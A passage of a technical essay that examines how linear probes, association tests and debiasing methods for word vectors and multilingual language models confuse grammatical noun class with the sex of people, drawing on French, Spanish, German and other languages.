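Suppose that |a|² = 4 and |b|² = 1, so that class contributes a vector twice as long as sex does, and that r = 0.95. A positive score here means that the probe labels the noun's sex correctly. An ordinary noun such as "la mère" scores 2 + 7.6 = 9.6. "La masculinité" scores 2 − 7.6 = −5.6, so the probe wrongly labels it female, and by a wide margin. Training accuracy is still 97.5 per cent, because the probe gets every ordinary noun right, and it would be about the same on held-out nouns from the same kind of list. With r = 0, the direction is 2b and "la masculinité" scores +2, so the probe correctly labels it male.

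A few dissociating nouns are not enough to correct a probe that simply subtracts averages. In this example r has to fall below 0.25, so more than 37.5 per cent of the training nouns must be dissociating.

The result depends on the lengths, which are invented. If the sex signal were at least as strong as the class signal, the probe would label "la masculinité" correctly at any r below 1. The right angle between a and b matters much less, because r is so close to 1 that any other angle would move the score of −5.6 by at most 0.2.

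Something similar happens with real probes for other properties. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes probes trained to detect whether a language model assigns a text high probability. On one set of statements, this probability had a correlation of 0.95 with truth, and the probes distinguished true statements from false ones well. On sets where probable statements tended to be false, the probes did worse than chance.

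An experiment on an image model shows that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what it has learned to detect. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) first fitted ordinary probes for objects such as horses. They then collected images without horses that the horse probe had misclassified, and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without horses. Its training images contained no horses, so it could learn only things that tend to appear with them. Across 148 objects, these second probes averaged 74 per cent accuracy at detecting the object itself, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probes.

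### What better-fitted classifiers can repair

Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, corrects the difference between averages for the way vectors vary within each group. If some dissociating nouns are in the training list, noun class varies among the female nouns and among the male ones, and the method gives it less weight. In the model above, when the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the corrected direction is proportional to

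b + k·r·a, with k = σ²/(σ² + (1 − r²)|a|²)

The factor k lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the contribution of class. With the same numbers as before and σ² = 0.1, k is about 0.20 and "la masculinité" scores +0.45 on the earlier scale, so a 2.5 per cent share of dissociating nouns is enough to correct the label. With σ² = 1, k is about 0.72 and the score is −3.5. When the sex signal is noisy, noun class still helps predict the labels, so the method continues to use it.

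*The Geometry of Truth* includes a proof that logistic regression finds the same direction as discriminant analysis, given unlimited data and groups that vary in the same way. Real training lists are limited. When a plane can separate the training nouns perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty approaches the plane that leaves the widest gap on both sides.

A probe that finds the widest gap between male and female examples may still rely on noun class. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that such a probe can use a correlated property even when the intended property alone would separate the training data perfectly. This happens if the correlated property also gives the right answer for the examples closest to the boundary.

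For instance, suppose the dissociating nouns in the training list have a sex signal four times as strong as that of ordinary nouns. Let x be a noun's position along a, which is +2 or −2, and y its position along b, which is +1 or −1 for ordinary nouns and +4 or −4 for the dissociating nouns in the list. A probe that uses only y classifies every training noun correctly and leaves a gap of 1 on each side. The score 0.3x + 0.4y also does, but with a gap of 2, so the fitting method selects it. A new dissociating noun with a sex signal of ordinary strength then scores −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 towards the correct label, so the probe misclassifies it. The probe's accuracy on new dissociating nouns therefore depends on which dissociating nouns are in the training list as well as how many.

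A probe can also memorise the exceptions and use class for everything else. Out of 1,000 training nouns with r = 0.95, only 25 are dissociating, and vectors with hundreds of entries contain enough detail that a probe could recognise those 25 individually. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) traces a similar failure in image classifiers to a tendency to memorise the smaller group. Discarding part of the larger group helped, but giving the rare examples more weight did not. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) relates the weight on a misleading property to how much easier it is to fit the exceptions than the whole training set.

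The method that best removes noun class need not be the best at isolating sex. Xiao and Li used three methods to estimate their grammatical direction from nouns for things. Removing the direction found by the difference of averages cut the gap between masculine and feminine nouns by 93 per cent on average, while removing the one found by discriminant analysis cut it by 44 per cent. This comparison favours the difference of averages, because removing the difference between two averages closes the gap between them by construction.

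When r = 1, every training noun's vector is s·(a + b) plus noise, so no fitting method can separate the two properties, however many nouns of this kind the list contains. Discriminant analysis gives k = 1, the same result as the difference of averages. Another method might give more weight to b, but the training data could not confirm that weighting.

### Articles, endings and pooled sentences

The explanation so far covers only class information stored with the noun. The sentence, the spelling and the researcher's own processing can all add more.

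The nearest source of information about a noun's class is its grammatical article. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, measured how much one word's contextual vector encodes about another word. They used five-word English sentences such as "The waitress betrayed the judge" and probed the other words for the subject's sex. In GPT, an early model that reads from left to right, the probe recovered it almost perfectly from every later word. In BERT, accuracy was around 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

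If the sex of "waitress" can reach the vector of "judge", the gender of "la" can reach the vector of the noun right after it. When "la sentinelle" refers to a man, the article strengthens the noun-class signal, which conflicts with his sex. In "une collègue", the article agrees with the woman's sex, so a probe could seem to detect her sex from the noun when it has only detected the gender of "une". The templates of Xiao and Li contain articles and other agreeing words, so their grammatical direction may partly reflect "le" and "la" rather than information stored with the nouns. Sukumaran and colleagues avoided this cue in some of their sentences by using "l'".

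Static vectors also pick up information about noun class from articles in the training text. In *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, Veeman and Basirat (2020) deleted all articles from the Swedish text used to make such vectors, and a classifier's accuracy on noun class fell from 91.37 to 85.61 per cent.

A noun's ending can mislead a probe for sex when the model splits it off as a separate piece. Suppose the probe trains on "directrice" (female director) and the researcher holds back "actrice" (actress) for testing. If the model splits both words before "trice", the probe has already seen the last piece of the test noun in training. A probe applied to that piece can learn that "trice" means female, and will then probably classify "la calculatrice" (calculator) as female too. Averaging the pieces, as Xiao and Li do, reduces the ending's influence but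 does not remove it.

Pooling averages the vectors of a whole sentence into one. In "Sa barbe est longue et blanche" (His beard is long and white), four of the six words are feminine, but only "barbe" has a link with men. Suppose that each of the four contributes the class vector a and only "barbe" contributes b. The ratio of the class part to the sex part in the average is then four times what it was in the noun alone. Because the condition on r depends on squared lengths, the limit falls by a factor of 16, from 0.25 to about 0.016. A probe trained on sentences of this kind would mislabel the beard at almost any positive correlation. Real sentences also contain other nouns with their own classes and often other clues to sex, but every agreeing word adds to the class signal.

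### When a probe for grammatical gender reads sex

A probe trained on noun class can likewise read sex. If a researcher labels nouns for people by class instead of sex, the difference of averages is 2a + 2r·b, and the probe gives a dissociating noun its correct class only if r < |a|²/|b|². With the numbers used above, this limit is 4, so the probe always succeeds. If sex were the stronger signal, with |b|² = 4 and |a|² = 1, the limit would be 0.25. For r above that, a probe for "grammatical gender" would label "la sentinelle" masculine whenever the sentry was a man.

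English has no noun classes, yet researchers have used English sentences to study gender as grammar. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) classifies the choice of "she" after "The heroine went home because" as a syntactic task. Pronouns do agree with nouns, but a model can solve this task from the meaning of "heroine", which includes being female.

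In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to many languages. They gave models sentences such as "Mary lied because" and found a single direction that controls the next pronoun. Replacing the value along this direction with the value from a sentence about James shifted the prediction from "she" towards "he". A direction learned in one language often worked in others, so they concluded that the languages share a syntactic mechanism.

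A shared representation of the person's sex would explain the transfer equally well, because every subject was a first name. Boguraev and colleagues found more transfer between languages with similar syntax, which supports their reading, but similar languages also tend to share names and have related pronouns. They checked the other two constructions using different grammatical labels, but could not do this for gender. French could allow a more direct test, because "elle" can also refer to a table. If the direction learned from Mary and James also controlled the pronoun for "la table", it would have to represent more than sex.

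## What word vectors showed: noun class distorts measures of gender bias

Researchers first measured the confusion between grammatical gender and sex in static word vectors. Work on gender bias in these vectors began with English, and the methods gave odd results in other languages. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, describe a case from Polish, where a standard test linked women with science and men with the humanities, the opposite of the association psychologists find in people. The Polish list of science words included feminine nouns, so their grammatical gender may have affected the result.

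### The association test

The standard test, called the word-embedding association test, comes from Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They adapted it from a psychological experiment in which people sort words as fast as they can and are quicker when they associate two categories with each other. The word-embedding test replaces reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

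The test needs a list M of male words such as "man" and "boy", a list F of female words such as "woman" and "girl", and two lists of target words, X and Y, such as career words and family words. The association of a target word w with men is

assoc(w) = average of cos(w, m) over M − average of cos(w, f) over F

which is positive if w lies closer to the male words. The effect size is

d = (average assoc over X − average assoc over Y) / (standard deviation of assoc over X and Y together)

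and can't exceed 2. To get a p-value, the researcher divides the target words into two equal lists in every possible way, and counts how often the difference is larger than the one observed. In English vectors from 840 billion words of web text, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that words such as "salary" lay closer to men's first names and words such as "wedding" closer to women's, with d = 1.81.

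In Spanish, "madre" (mother) and "hija" (daughter) are feminine nouns as well as words for females. The vector model from the previous section shows what this does to the test. A female word there has the vector a + b, where a comes from noun class and b from sex, and a male word has −a − b. Let a target noun have the vector g·a + t·b, where g is +1 for feminine nouns and −1 for masculine ones. The number t is the strength of the noun's link with women. It is 1 for "mother", zero for a neutral noun, and perhaps −0.1 for a noun with a weak link to men. If the vectors have similar lengths, assoc(w) is roughly proportional to

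−(g|a|² + t|b|²)

The test therefore adds noun class to sex association. Because t is small for nouns like "salary", noun class can outweigh sex association even when b is longer than a.

If one target list has more feminine nouns than the other, its scores will shift toward female, whatever its words mean. If both lists have the same share, class cancels out of the difference between them but still spreads out the scores within each list, which raises the standard deviation and lowers d. Suppose that topic moves every score by 1 in either direction, and class moves it by 2 in either direction. Without class, d would be 2, but with half of each list feminine, it is 2/√5, or about 0.89. If the career list had four more feminine nouns than the family list, out of eight nouns in each, the difference would vanish, and with five more it would reverse.

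### Class outweighs topic

McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, measured both effects in the same vectors. They had presented the work at a workshop in 2017, making it the earliest study here. They trained ten sets of vectors per language on film and television subtitles in English, Dutch, German and Spanish, using 5,700 documents in each language. Dutch is a useful comparison because its two noun classes, common and neuter, don't correspond to male and female.

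The association of men with careers and women with family was statistically reliable in English (d = 1.6) and Dutch (d = 1.0), but not in German (d = 0.85, p = 0.08) or Spanish (p above 0.3). The difference in association, summed over the words, was larger in German (1.53) than in English (0.61), so the lower German effect size doesn't simply mean less bias. It was lower because the German scores were much more spread out, an effect that noun class would have.

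To measure the effect of noun class itself, McCurdy and Serbetçi used names of objects that have opposite genders in German and Spanish. The moon is masculine in German ("der Mond") and feminine in Spanish ("la luna"), and the sun is the reverse. In both languages the masculine nouns lay closer to the male words, with an effect size of 1.9, almost the maximum. The meaning of "moon" can't explain this, since the word is on the masculine side in German and the feminine side in Spanish.

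They also built a small crossed noun set for German and Spanish, with five masculine and five feminine nouns for each topic. The summed difference between career and family words was close to zero for masculine nouns (−0.03 in German and 0.01 in Spanish) but larger for feminine nouns (0.80 in German and 0.19 in Spanish). If class and sex association simply added up, as in the vector model, the difference should be the same in both classes. The model may be too simple, but five nouns per group are also very few. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan use at least eight words in every list to make the test robust, and the German result for feminine nouns is only weakly significant (p = 0.04).

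This part of the design does separate noun class from sex association, because it varies the topic while noun class stays fixed. It can't test lexical sex, and "career" is a much weaker test of meaning than "masculinité".

McCurdy and Serbetçi then replaced every word of the training text with its dictionary form, so that "la" and "el", for example, no longer differed. The association between class and sex almost disappeared, with the summed difference falling from 2.62 in German and 2.38 in Spanish to below 0.2. This is good evidence that the effect comes from agreement. But the career-family bias also fell in English, which has no noun classes. The procedure had turned "she" into "he", so it also deleted evidence about people's sex.

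### Why removing the "he–she" line left class in place

Gonen and colleagues asked whether noun class affects nouns for things. They took 529 pairs of such nouns in English from a standard list of word pairs, with translations into Italian and German, and compared pairs whose translations share a gender with pairs that don't. Because words of the same gender might also be closer in meaning, they used the original English pairs as a reference.

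| Average cosine in | Pairs that share a gender | Pairs that don't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| English, for the Italian pairs | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| English, for the German pairs | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

The comparison with English matters most for German. More than half of the German difference also appears in English, where noun class can't cause it, so the German nouns that share a gender happened to be closer in meaning. Subtracting the English difference leaves an estimated class effect of 0.033 in German and 0.048 in Italian. Even an effect this small changes which words count as neighbours. Among the Italian pairs that people rate as most similar, one word was on average the other's 4,884th nearest neighbour if they shared a gender and the 12,947th if they didn't. In English, the pairs that differ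 in gender in Italian were closer together than the pairs that share one.

Noun class also made words for inanimate things look gender-biased. Gonen and colleagues measured where nouns fall on the line between the Italian words for "he" and "she". "Secolo" (century, masculine) scored 0.073 towards "he" and "zuppa" (soup, feminine) scored 0.079 towards "she". These scores are similar in size to those for occupations on the equivalent English line, where "manager" scored 0.06 towards "he" and "nurse" scored 0.10 towards "she".

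The usual remedy for bias at the time was a 2016 method by Bolukbasi and colleagues. It finds a gender direction from ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", then sets every neutral word's position along that direction to zero. When Gonen and colleagues applied it to the Italian nouns, every noun for a thing became neutral on the gender direction, but the difference between same-gender and different-gender pairs fell only from 0.057 to 0.049. This drop is one sixth of the excess over English.

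There are two plausible reasons. One is that the line from male to female words in the vector model runs along a + b, so removing it takes away only a fraction |a|²/(|a|² + |b|²) of the class effect. A fraction of one sixth would mean that, for words like "she" and "he", the squared length of the sex signal is five times that of the class signal. The other is that class lies along many directions. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan later found support for this in five languages. After they removed the single direction that best separated masculine from feminine nouns, a new classifier could still tell the classes apart with an average accuracy of 75 per cent. In either case, a score of zero on a gender direction doesn't mean that a word's vector contains no information about gender.

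Gonen and colleagues had more success when they changed the training text, using a program that let them alter the words around a noun without altering the noun. In Italian they changed the surrounding words to feminine forms wherever they could, and in German they replaced them with dictionary forms. This removed 92 per cent of the excess over English in Italian and 100 per cent in German. The new vectors also matched human ratings of word similarity slightly better.

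Italian has two masculine counterparts of "delle" (of the, feminine plural), the common "dei" and the rarer "degli". If a program turns every "delle" into "degli", the nouns' gender can still be inferred, because "degli" then mostly marks feminine nouns. Before Gonen and colleagues dealt with this problem, they had removed only 35 per cent of the excess. In German, "eine" (a) is nearly always feminine but has a rare masculine reading, so a program that looks for words with a masculine form may leave it unchanged.

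This experiment is stronger evidence about cause than a probe's accuracy, because it changes the agreement and measures the result. However, it doesn't separate class from sex, because all the nouns were for things and had no sex signal to preserve or lose. The list of Italian replacements also pairs "lui" (he) with "lei" (she), so if vectors were trained on this text, those of nouns for people would lose some evidence about sex too.

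### Subtracting one direction from another

In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) wanted to keep noun class and measure sex separately, so they estimated a direction for each in Spanish and French word vectors.

The first direction, v_pairs, comes from word pairs such as "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man). Zhou and colleagues subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and found the direction along which these differences vary most. The second, v_gram, comes from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. They used linear discriminant analysis to find the direction that best separates the two classes. This direction predicted the class of held-out nouns with 92 per cent accuracy in Spanish and 83 per cent in French.

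The two directions had a cosine of 0.389, so they overlap. To remove the overlap, Zhou and colleagues computed a third direction:

v_sem = v_pairs − (v_pairs · v_gram) v_gram

where v_gram has length 1. The expression in brackets measures how far v_pairs extends along v_gram, and the formula subtracts that part. What remains, v_sem, is at right angles to v_gram, and Zhou and colleagues call it the semantic gender direction.

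If v_gram runs exactly along a, then v_sem runs along b, and a probe using v_sem would correctly place "la masculinité" on the male side. The measured overlap of 0.389 also fits the Italian result. Its square, 0.15, is the share of v_pairs that lies along v_gram, and the standard remedy removed a similar share of the class effect in Italian, about 0.17. The match may be a coincidence, since the languages and methods differ.

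But the formula relies on an estimate, v_gram, and any error in it carries over into v_sem. Zhou and colleagues describe their 6,000 nouns as common nouns, and their examples include "woman" as well as "water" and "table". Nouns for people would tilt v_gram towards sex. If v_gram runs along a + 0.1b instead of a, and |b|² is five times |a|², then v_sem is about 0.86b − 0.43a. Class now counts with the wrong sign, so "la mesa" (table) leans slightly towards male because it is a feminine noun.

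The results give limited evidence on whether this happened. In a plot of selected Spanish words, most nouns for things lie close to zero on v_sem, as they should. The words for people are less informative because they come in pairs such as "enfermero" (male nurse) and "enfermera" (female nurse), in which class and lexical sex always agree. For simplicity, Zhou and colleagues left out nouns with only one form, such as the French "médecin". Those nouns could have shown whether v_sem follows class or sex.

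Their other measure is better at separating the two, and doesn't need v_gram at all. For an occupation with two forms, it compares how strongly each form leans towards its own sex:

bias = |assoc(masculine form)| − |assoc(feminine form)|

At least in the vector model, noun class and lexical sex each shift the two forms equally far in opposite directions, so both effects cancel and leave the occupation's own sex association. Zhou and colleagues compared these Spanish scores with ordinary association scores for the same occupations in English and found a correlation of 0.45. "Nurse", for example, leaned female in both languages. English has no noun classes, so the correlation suggests that the Spanish scores reflect something about the occupations themselves.

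Feminine forms were more strongly associated with female than masculine forms were with male. Zhou and colleagues treat this as bias, but a simpler explanation could be that Spanish speakers use masculine forms for mixed groups and for people of unknown sex. The vector for "doctor" therefore averages over men and women, while "doctora" nearly always means a woman. To correct the imbalance, Zhou and colleagues moved the two forms to equal distances from zero on v_sem. This cut the difference in association between masculine and feminine occupation words from 3.69 to 0.31 in Spanish and from 2.34 to 0.24 in French.

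### "Fuerza" and the bias that class had hidden

The Spanish noun "fuerza" (strength) is feminine, but the stereotype links strength with men. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan used this dissociating noun to introduce their study of French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish. They wanted to find out whether removing noun class changes bias scores.

They collected 6,000 masculine and feminine nouns for things and trained a linear classifier to separate the masculine nouns from the feminine ones by the widest gap. They then removed the classifier's direction from all the vectors and repeated the process. Accuracy fell from over 96 per cent to 50 per cent, the rate for guessing, over about 15 rounds. Zhou and colleagues had estimated a single direction.

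The effect sizes below come from two association tests. A positive score means that men are associated with science or careers, as in the stereotype.

| Language | Science–humanities, before | After | Career–family, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| German | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Italian | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Polish | −0.26 | −0.07 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
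| Spanish | −0.32 | 0.04 | 1.31 | 1.52 |

All ten scores rose, by 0.24 on average. The odd results for science in Polish and Spanish moved close to zero but still did not show the usual stereotype. After the removal, all five career scores were statistically significant, but only German had a significant science score.

Noun class could explain the science results. The lists of humanities words had consistently more masculine nouns than the lists of science words, which would make the humanities look male. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan point out that other word lists could shift the scores the other way, so the rise is not a general rule. Removing class also reduces the spread of the scores, which raises d even if the difference between the lists stays the same or shrinks a little.

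To check the removal, the association test was run on nouns of similar meaning but opposite gender, such as the Italian "molecola" (molecule, feminine) and "atomo" (atom, masculine). Before the removal, feminine nouns were strongly associated with words like "mother", with effect sizes between 1.55 and 1.85. Afterwards, the effect sizes fell to between 0.30 and 0.58 in French, German and Italian, but were still 1.34 in Polish and 1.23 in Spanish, even though the classifiers could no longer detect noun class in Spanish.

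The effect sizes understate how much of the class effect was removed. If class contributes c to each score, and everything else adds a spread of n, then d = 2c/√(c² + n²). As c grows, d levels off near 2, so a large fall in c produces only a modest fall in d. If n did not change, the Spanish drop from 1.83 to 1.23 means that the class effect shrank by about two thirds, and the French drop from 1.82 to 0.40 means that it shrank by about nine tenths.

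"Fuerza" had an effect size of 1.0 towards female before the removal and 0.01 towards male afterwards. So its female score came from something that the procedure removed, almost certainly its class. But no male association appeared. The vectors may never have linked strength with men, the procedure may have removed that link along with the class, or what remained of the class may have cancelled out a surviving male association. The last is a serious possibility in Spanish, where a third of the class effect seems to have survived.

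One noun is not enough to decide between these explanations. Comparing "fuerza" with a feminine noun associated with women, such as "ternura" (tenderness), would help, because any leftover effect of noun class would shift both words in the same direction. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan tested 2,000 nouns individually in each language, but they report only that over 90 per cent moved towards neutral, not the result for each noun.

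They also tested whether the vectors had lost information about sex. Analogies such as "man is to woman as nephew is to niece" depend on lexical sex, and accuracy on a set that included them stayed at 82 per cent in Spanish and rose from 54 to 57 per cent in Polish. The set also contained analogies about capital cities, so a small loss on the family words could have gone unnoticed. Words like "niece" are also strongly associated with sex, and that association may survive a procedure that erases the weaker one of a word like "strength".

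### What the studies assume about nouns for things

Nouns for things can be associated with one sex, even though the things themselves have none. These methods rely on the assumption that only noun class separates "la mesa" (table) from "el libro" (book). Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan kept "la moda" (fashion) and "el baloncesto" (basketball) out of their test lists because of such associations, but their filter for the 6,000 training nouns removed only words for living beings.

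A few such nouns do no harm if they balance. In the vector model, the average feminine noun minus the average masculine noun is

2a + (average t of feminine nouns − average t of masculine nouns) b

The estimated class direction contains no sex component if the average of t is the same in both classes, even when many individual nouns are associated with one sex. "La cravate" (tie) and "le soutien-gorge" (bra) would slightly offset nouns such as "la jupe" (skirt). With 3,000 nouns in each class, accidental differences should be small. The assumption of equal averages fails if feminine nouns for things lean towards women on average, whether because of their topics or because class itself affects how people write about them. The estimated direction would then contain some sex, and each round of removal would take out more of it.

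Filtering is also imperfect. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan had lists of words for living beings in French and Spanish, and used machine translation to make the lists for other languages. They checked most of the lists against a database that marks nouns for people, but had none for German. Some words for people may therefore have remained.

Another assumption is that word vectors encode noun class the same way in "enfermera" (female nurse) as in "mesa" (table). Without it, a direction learned from words for things like tables and books can't remove class from words for nurses. Gonen and colleagues don't need this assumption because they studied only words for things, but Zhou and colleagues do, and so do Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan. Neither of these two studies tested it with nouns such as "víctima" (victim) or "persona" (person), which are feminine whatever the person's sex.

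### What later work has tested in contextual models

Because static vectors can't represent referent sex, the four studies concern only lexical sex and sex association. Later work has tested some of their findings in contextual models.

The most basic finding, that vectors contain noun class, also holds for contextual models. Veeman and Basirat trained a classifier on Swedish nouns in ELMo, an early contextual model. It identified the class of 93.8 per cent of nouns from the model's first layer, which doesn't use context, and 91.2 per cent from the last. Swedish has common and neuter nouns, as Dutch does, so the classifier can't have relied on a match between class and sex. Conti and Wisniewski's experiment with artificial French also supports the idea that agreement produces the class signal.

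The two-direction approach took longer to reach contextual models. Xiao and Li, who extended it to them in 2026, found no earlier attempt.

*Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) cites a 2020 German study by Bartl and colleagues, which found that the form of a job title mattered more than stereotypes. Titles with the feminine ending -in were more strongly associated with women in every profession, including those with about as many men as women. Bartl and colleagues concluded that grammatical gender confounds the measurement of bias. But "Lehrerin" means a female teacher, so its link with women also reflects lexical sex, and this comparison can't separate that from grammatical gender.

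Klein and colleagues trained a Dutch version of BERT and looked at sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" (She is a plumber). The vector for "loodgieter" often stayed on the male side of their gender direction despite "zij". Dutch noun class is unlikely to explain this, because "loodgieter" belongs to the common class, which doesn't distinguish male from female. The result suggests that, in a contextual vector, a noun's strong association with one sex can outweigh the sex of the person it refers to. The same experiment would be harder to interpret in Spanish, where a female plumber is usually "una fontanera", because the noun's class and ending change with the person's sex.

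## Where studies of multilingual models leave the two unseparated

Many language models handle dozens of languages with the same weights, and researchers have asked whether these models represent gender the same way in each language. They usually test this by transfer, training a probe for gender on one language, applying it to another, and taking high accuracy as evidence that the two languages share a representation.

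The shared property could be grammatical gender or sex. Sex is easier to share, because a mother is female in every language, whereas the sun is masculine in French ("le soleil") and feminine in German ("die Sonne"). But a model could also use one direction for all nouns that take feminine forms, with "Sonne" on one side and "soleil" on the other. A probe would transfer between the two languages in either case. To find out which property it detects, we have to look at the words the researchers labelled and tested.

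### Shared directions in biographies

Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) wrote in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* that they knew of no earlier study of whether languages share a representation of gender. They studied mBERT, a version of BERT trained on 104 languages, using short biographies in English, French and Spanish. They labelled each biography with the person's sex, inferred from names and pronouns. They then averaged the model's final-layer vectors over the whole text and fitted a linear probe in each language.

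A probe trained on English labelled 96 per cent of the French biographies correctly, compared with 98 per cent for one trained on French and 71 per cent for always answering "male". English nouns have no grammatical gender, so the English probe must have learned something about people's sex, if only which names and pronouns go with each sex.

They then removed one gender direction after another from the vectors, as Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan did with static vectors. The table gives the accuracy of a new probe, in per cent, after 100 rounds.

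| Language tested | Nothing removed | English directions removed | French directions removed | Spanish directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3 | 53.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| French | 97.8 | 95.1 | 71.4 | 94.9 |
| Spanish | 85.7 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 72.5 |

Removing one language's directions lowered accuracy in that language to the rate for always giving the more common answer, but had little effect on the other two languages. Gonen and colleagues explain this by comparing the directions across languages. The strongest English and French directions had a cosine of 0.777, and the second and third pairs had cosines of 0.597 and 0.453. Across all pairs among the first 100 directions, the average absolute cosine was 0.037. The languages therefore share a few strong directions, which are enough for a probe to transfer, and each has weaker directions of its own.

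Equating the shared directions with sex and the others with noun class doesn't fit the results well. English keeps nearly all its accuracy after the French directions are removed, so it has directions of its own too, and these can't come from noun class. If agreement contributed much, French and Spanish should also have more in common with each other than with English, but French accuracy falls to almost the same level whether the Spanish directions are removed (94.9 per cent) or the English ones (95.1 per cent). Accuracy is a coarse measure here, since a probe needs only one surviving direction, so French and Spanish could still share a small noun-class component.

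### A gender feature in 15 languages

Later work looked for the shared representation inside larger models. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-3-8B, trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. It concludes that both models often encode grammatical concepts such as gender, number and tense in features that many languages share.

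They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's vector x as a sum of fixed directions:

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error

Each direction v is a feature, and the number f in front of it measures how active the feature is. Training keeps most of these numbers at zero, so that a few features account for each vector. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

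The gender labels came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts with grammatical labels on each word. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept in each language, using vectors from layer 16, the middle of the model. They added the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, so the total included class information from every agreeing word. Then they estimated how strongly each feature influenced the probe's output and kept the 32 most influential.

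Different languages shared up to half of these features for the same concept. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. To test whether the probes needed the shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues deleted every feature that ranked in the top 32 for at least two languages. The average accuracy of the Llama probes fell to 61 per cent. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it almost as much, to 64 per cent. These averages cover all the grammatical concepts, not just gender.

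In a French treebank, the gender label on a noun gives its grammatical class. Universal Dependencies' *Gender*, the guideline for English, restricts the label to third-person pronouns such as "he", "she" and "it", so nouns such as "mother" get no label. For the English Web Treebank, Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* list 4,837 words with a gender label, all of them pronouns and 580 of them feminine. A smaller English treebank, ParTUT, departs from the guideline, and *Treebank Statistics* list 403 nouns with a gender label there. The feminine ones include "women" and "Madam", but also "policymakers" and "wellbeing", whose labels neither class nor sex can explain.

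These counts may differ a little from those in the 2017 release that Brinkmann and colleagues used. Even so, an English "gender" probe trained on such labels learns mostly to detect pronouns, and the choice between "he" and "she" depends on the person's sex. English may not be one of the 15 languages, because 15 of the 23 in the study have noun classes even if English is not counted. But it is one of the three languages in which Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether a gender feature affects what the model writes.

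### Steering with Louis and Charlotte

For this test, the model translated sentences between English, French and German while Brinkmann and colleagues held one feature at a multiple of its highest normal value. The gender sentences were about named people. "Louis a accepté, parce" (Louis accepted, because) should continue with "qu'il", and the same sentence about Charlotte with "qu'elle". The German pair was Lukas and Hannah, and the English pair was Sam and Sarah. A translation counted as a success if the feature changed the probe's label for it.

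Brinkmann and colleagues plot the success rates, based on 64 examples per setting, but don't give the numbers in the text. They report that a single feature was often enough to change the output, for instance from a feminine pronoun to a masculine one, but for some concepts it often wasn't.

All these sentences test referent sex. A feature that represents "this person is female" would turn "il" into "elle", "er" into "sie" and "he" into "she" even if it were unrelated to noun class. It could also help the probes, because treebank sentences often mention people. The 32 most influential features in each language could include a feature of this kind as well as others that track the class of nouns like "table".

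Another result makes this more plausible. The shared features for masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6 per cent, compared with an average of 13.9 per cent between concepts. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to words such as "il", which are both masculine and singular. If some of the influential features respond mainly to pronouns, intervening on them could well change a pronoun but may have little effect on "la table".

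The autoencoder also learned its features from mostly English text, where a feature for sex would be useful but one for noun class would not. But when its reconstructions replaced the original vectors, they recovered about 93 per cent of what the layer contributes to predicting the text, in French as well as in English. The autoencoder is therefore unlikely to miss French grammar entirely, but it may still lack features for noun class, because agreement accounts for only part of that prediction.

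The best argument for a grammatical reading is that the French and German probes were trained on labels for all kinds of words, including nouns for things and the adjectives that agree with them. A feature that detects only people's sex would help such a probe little. Brinkmann and colleagues chose the feature for steering from those that influenced the probes in several languages. If that feature also changes the pronoun for Charlotte, it may represent feminine agreement in general.

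However, they chose the feature whose activity was easiest to interpret, and a feature that responds to "she", "mother" and "Charlotte" is easier to interpret than one that responds to a mixture of nouns like "table" and "idea". They also noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe had less effect on what the model wrote. A feature's effect on the probes therefore can't replace a test on nouns without sex. Their check for side effects doesn't provide that test, because it treats gender as a single concept and tests whether steering it also changes number or tense.

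The experiment supports the claim that languages share a feature that affects pronouns for people. Whether the feature is grammatical depends on how it affects pronouns for objects, such as a table.

### First names again in 2026

Boguraev and colleagues also tested gender only with sentences about people. Their choice of languages makes the problem easier to see, because four of the 13 languages in their gender experiment (English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean) have no noun classes. The Chinese sentences identify the person by a title, as in "Mr He" and "Mrs Yuan", and the model has to choose between the written forms of "he" and "she".

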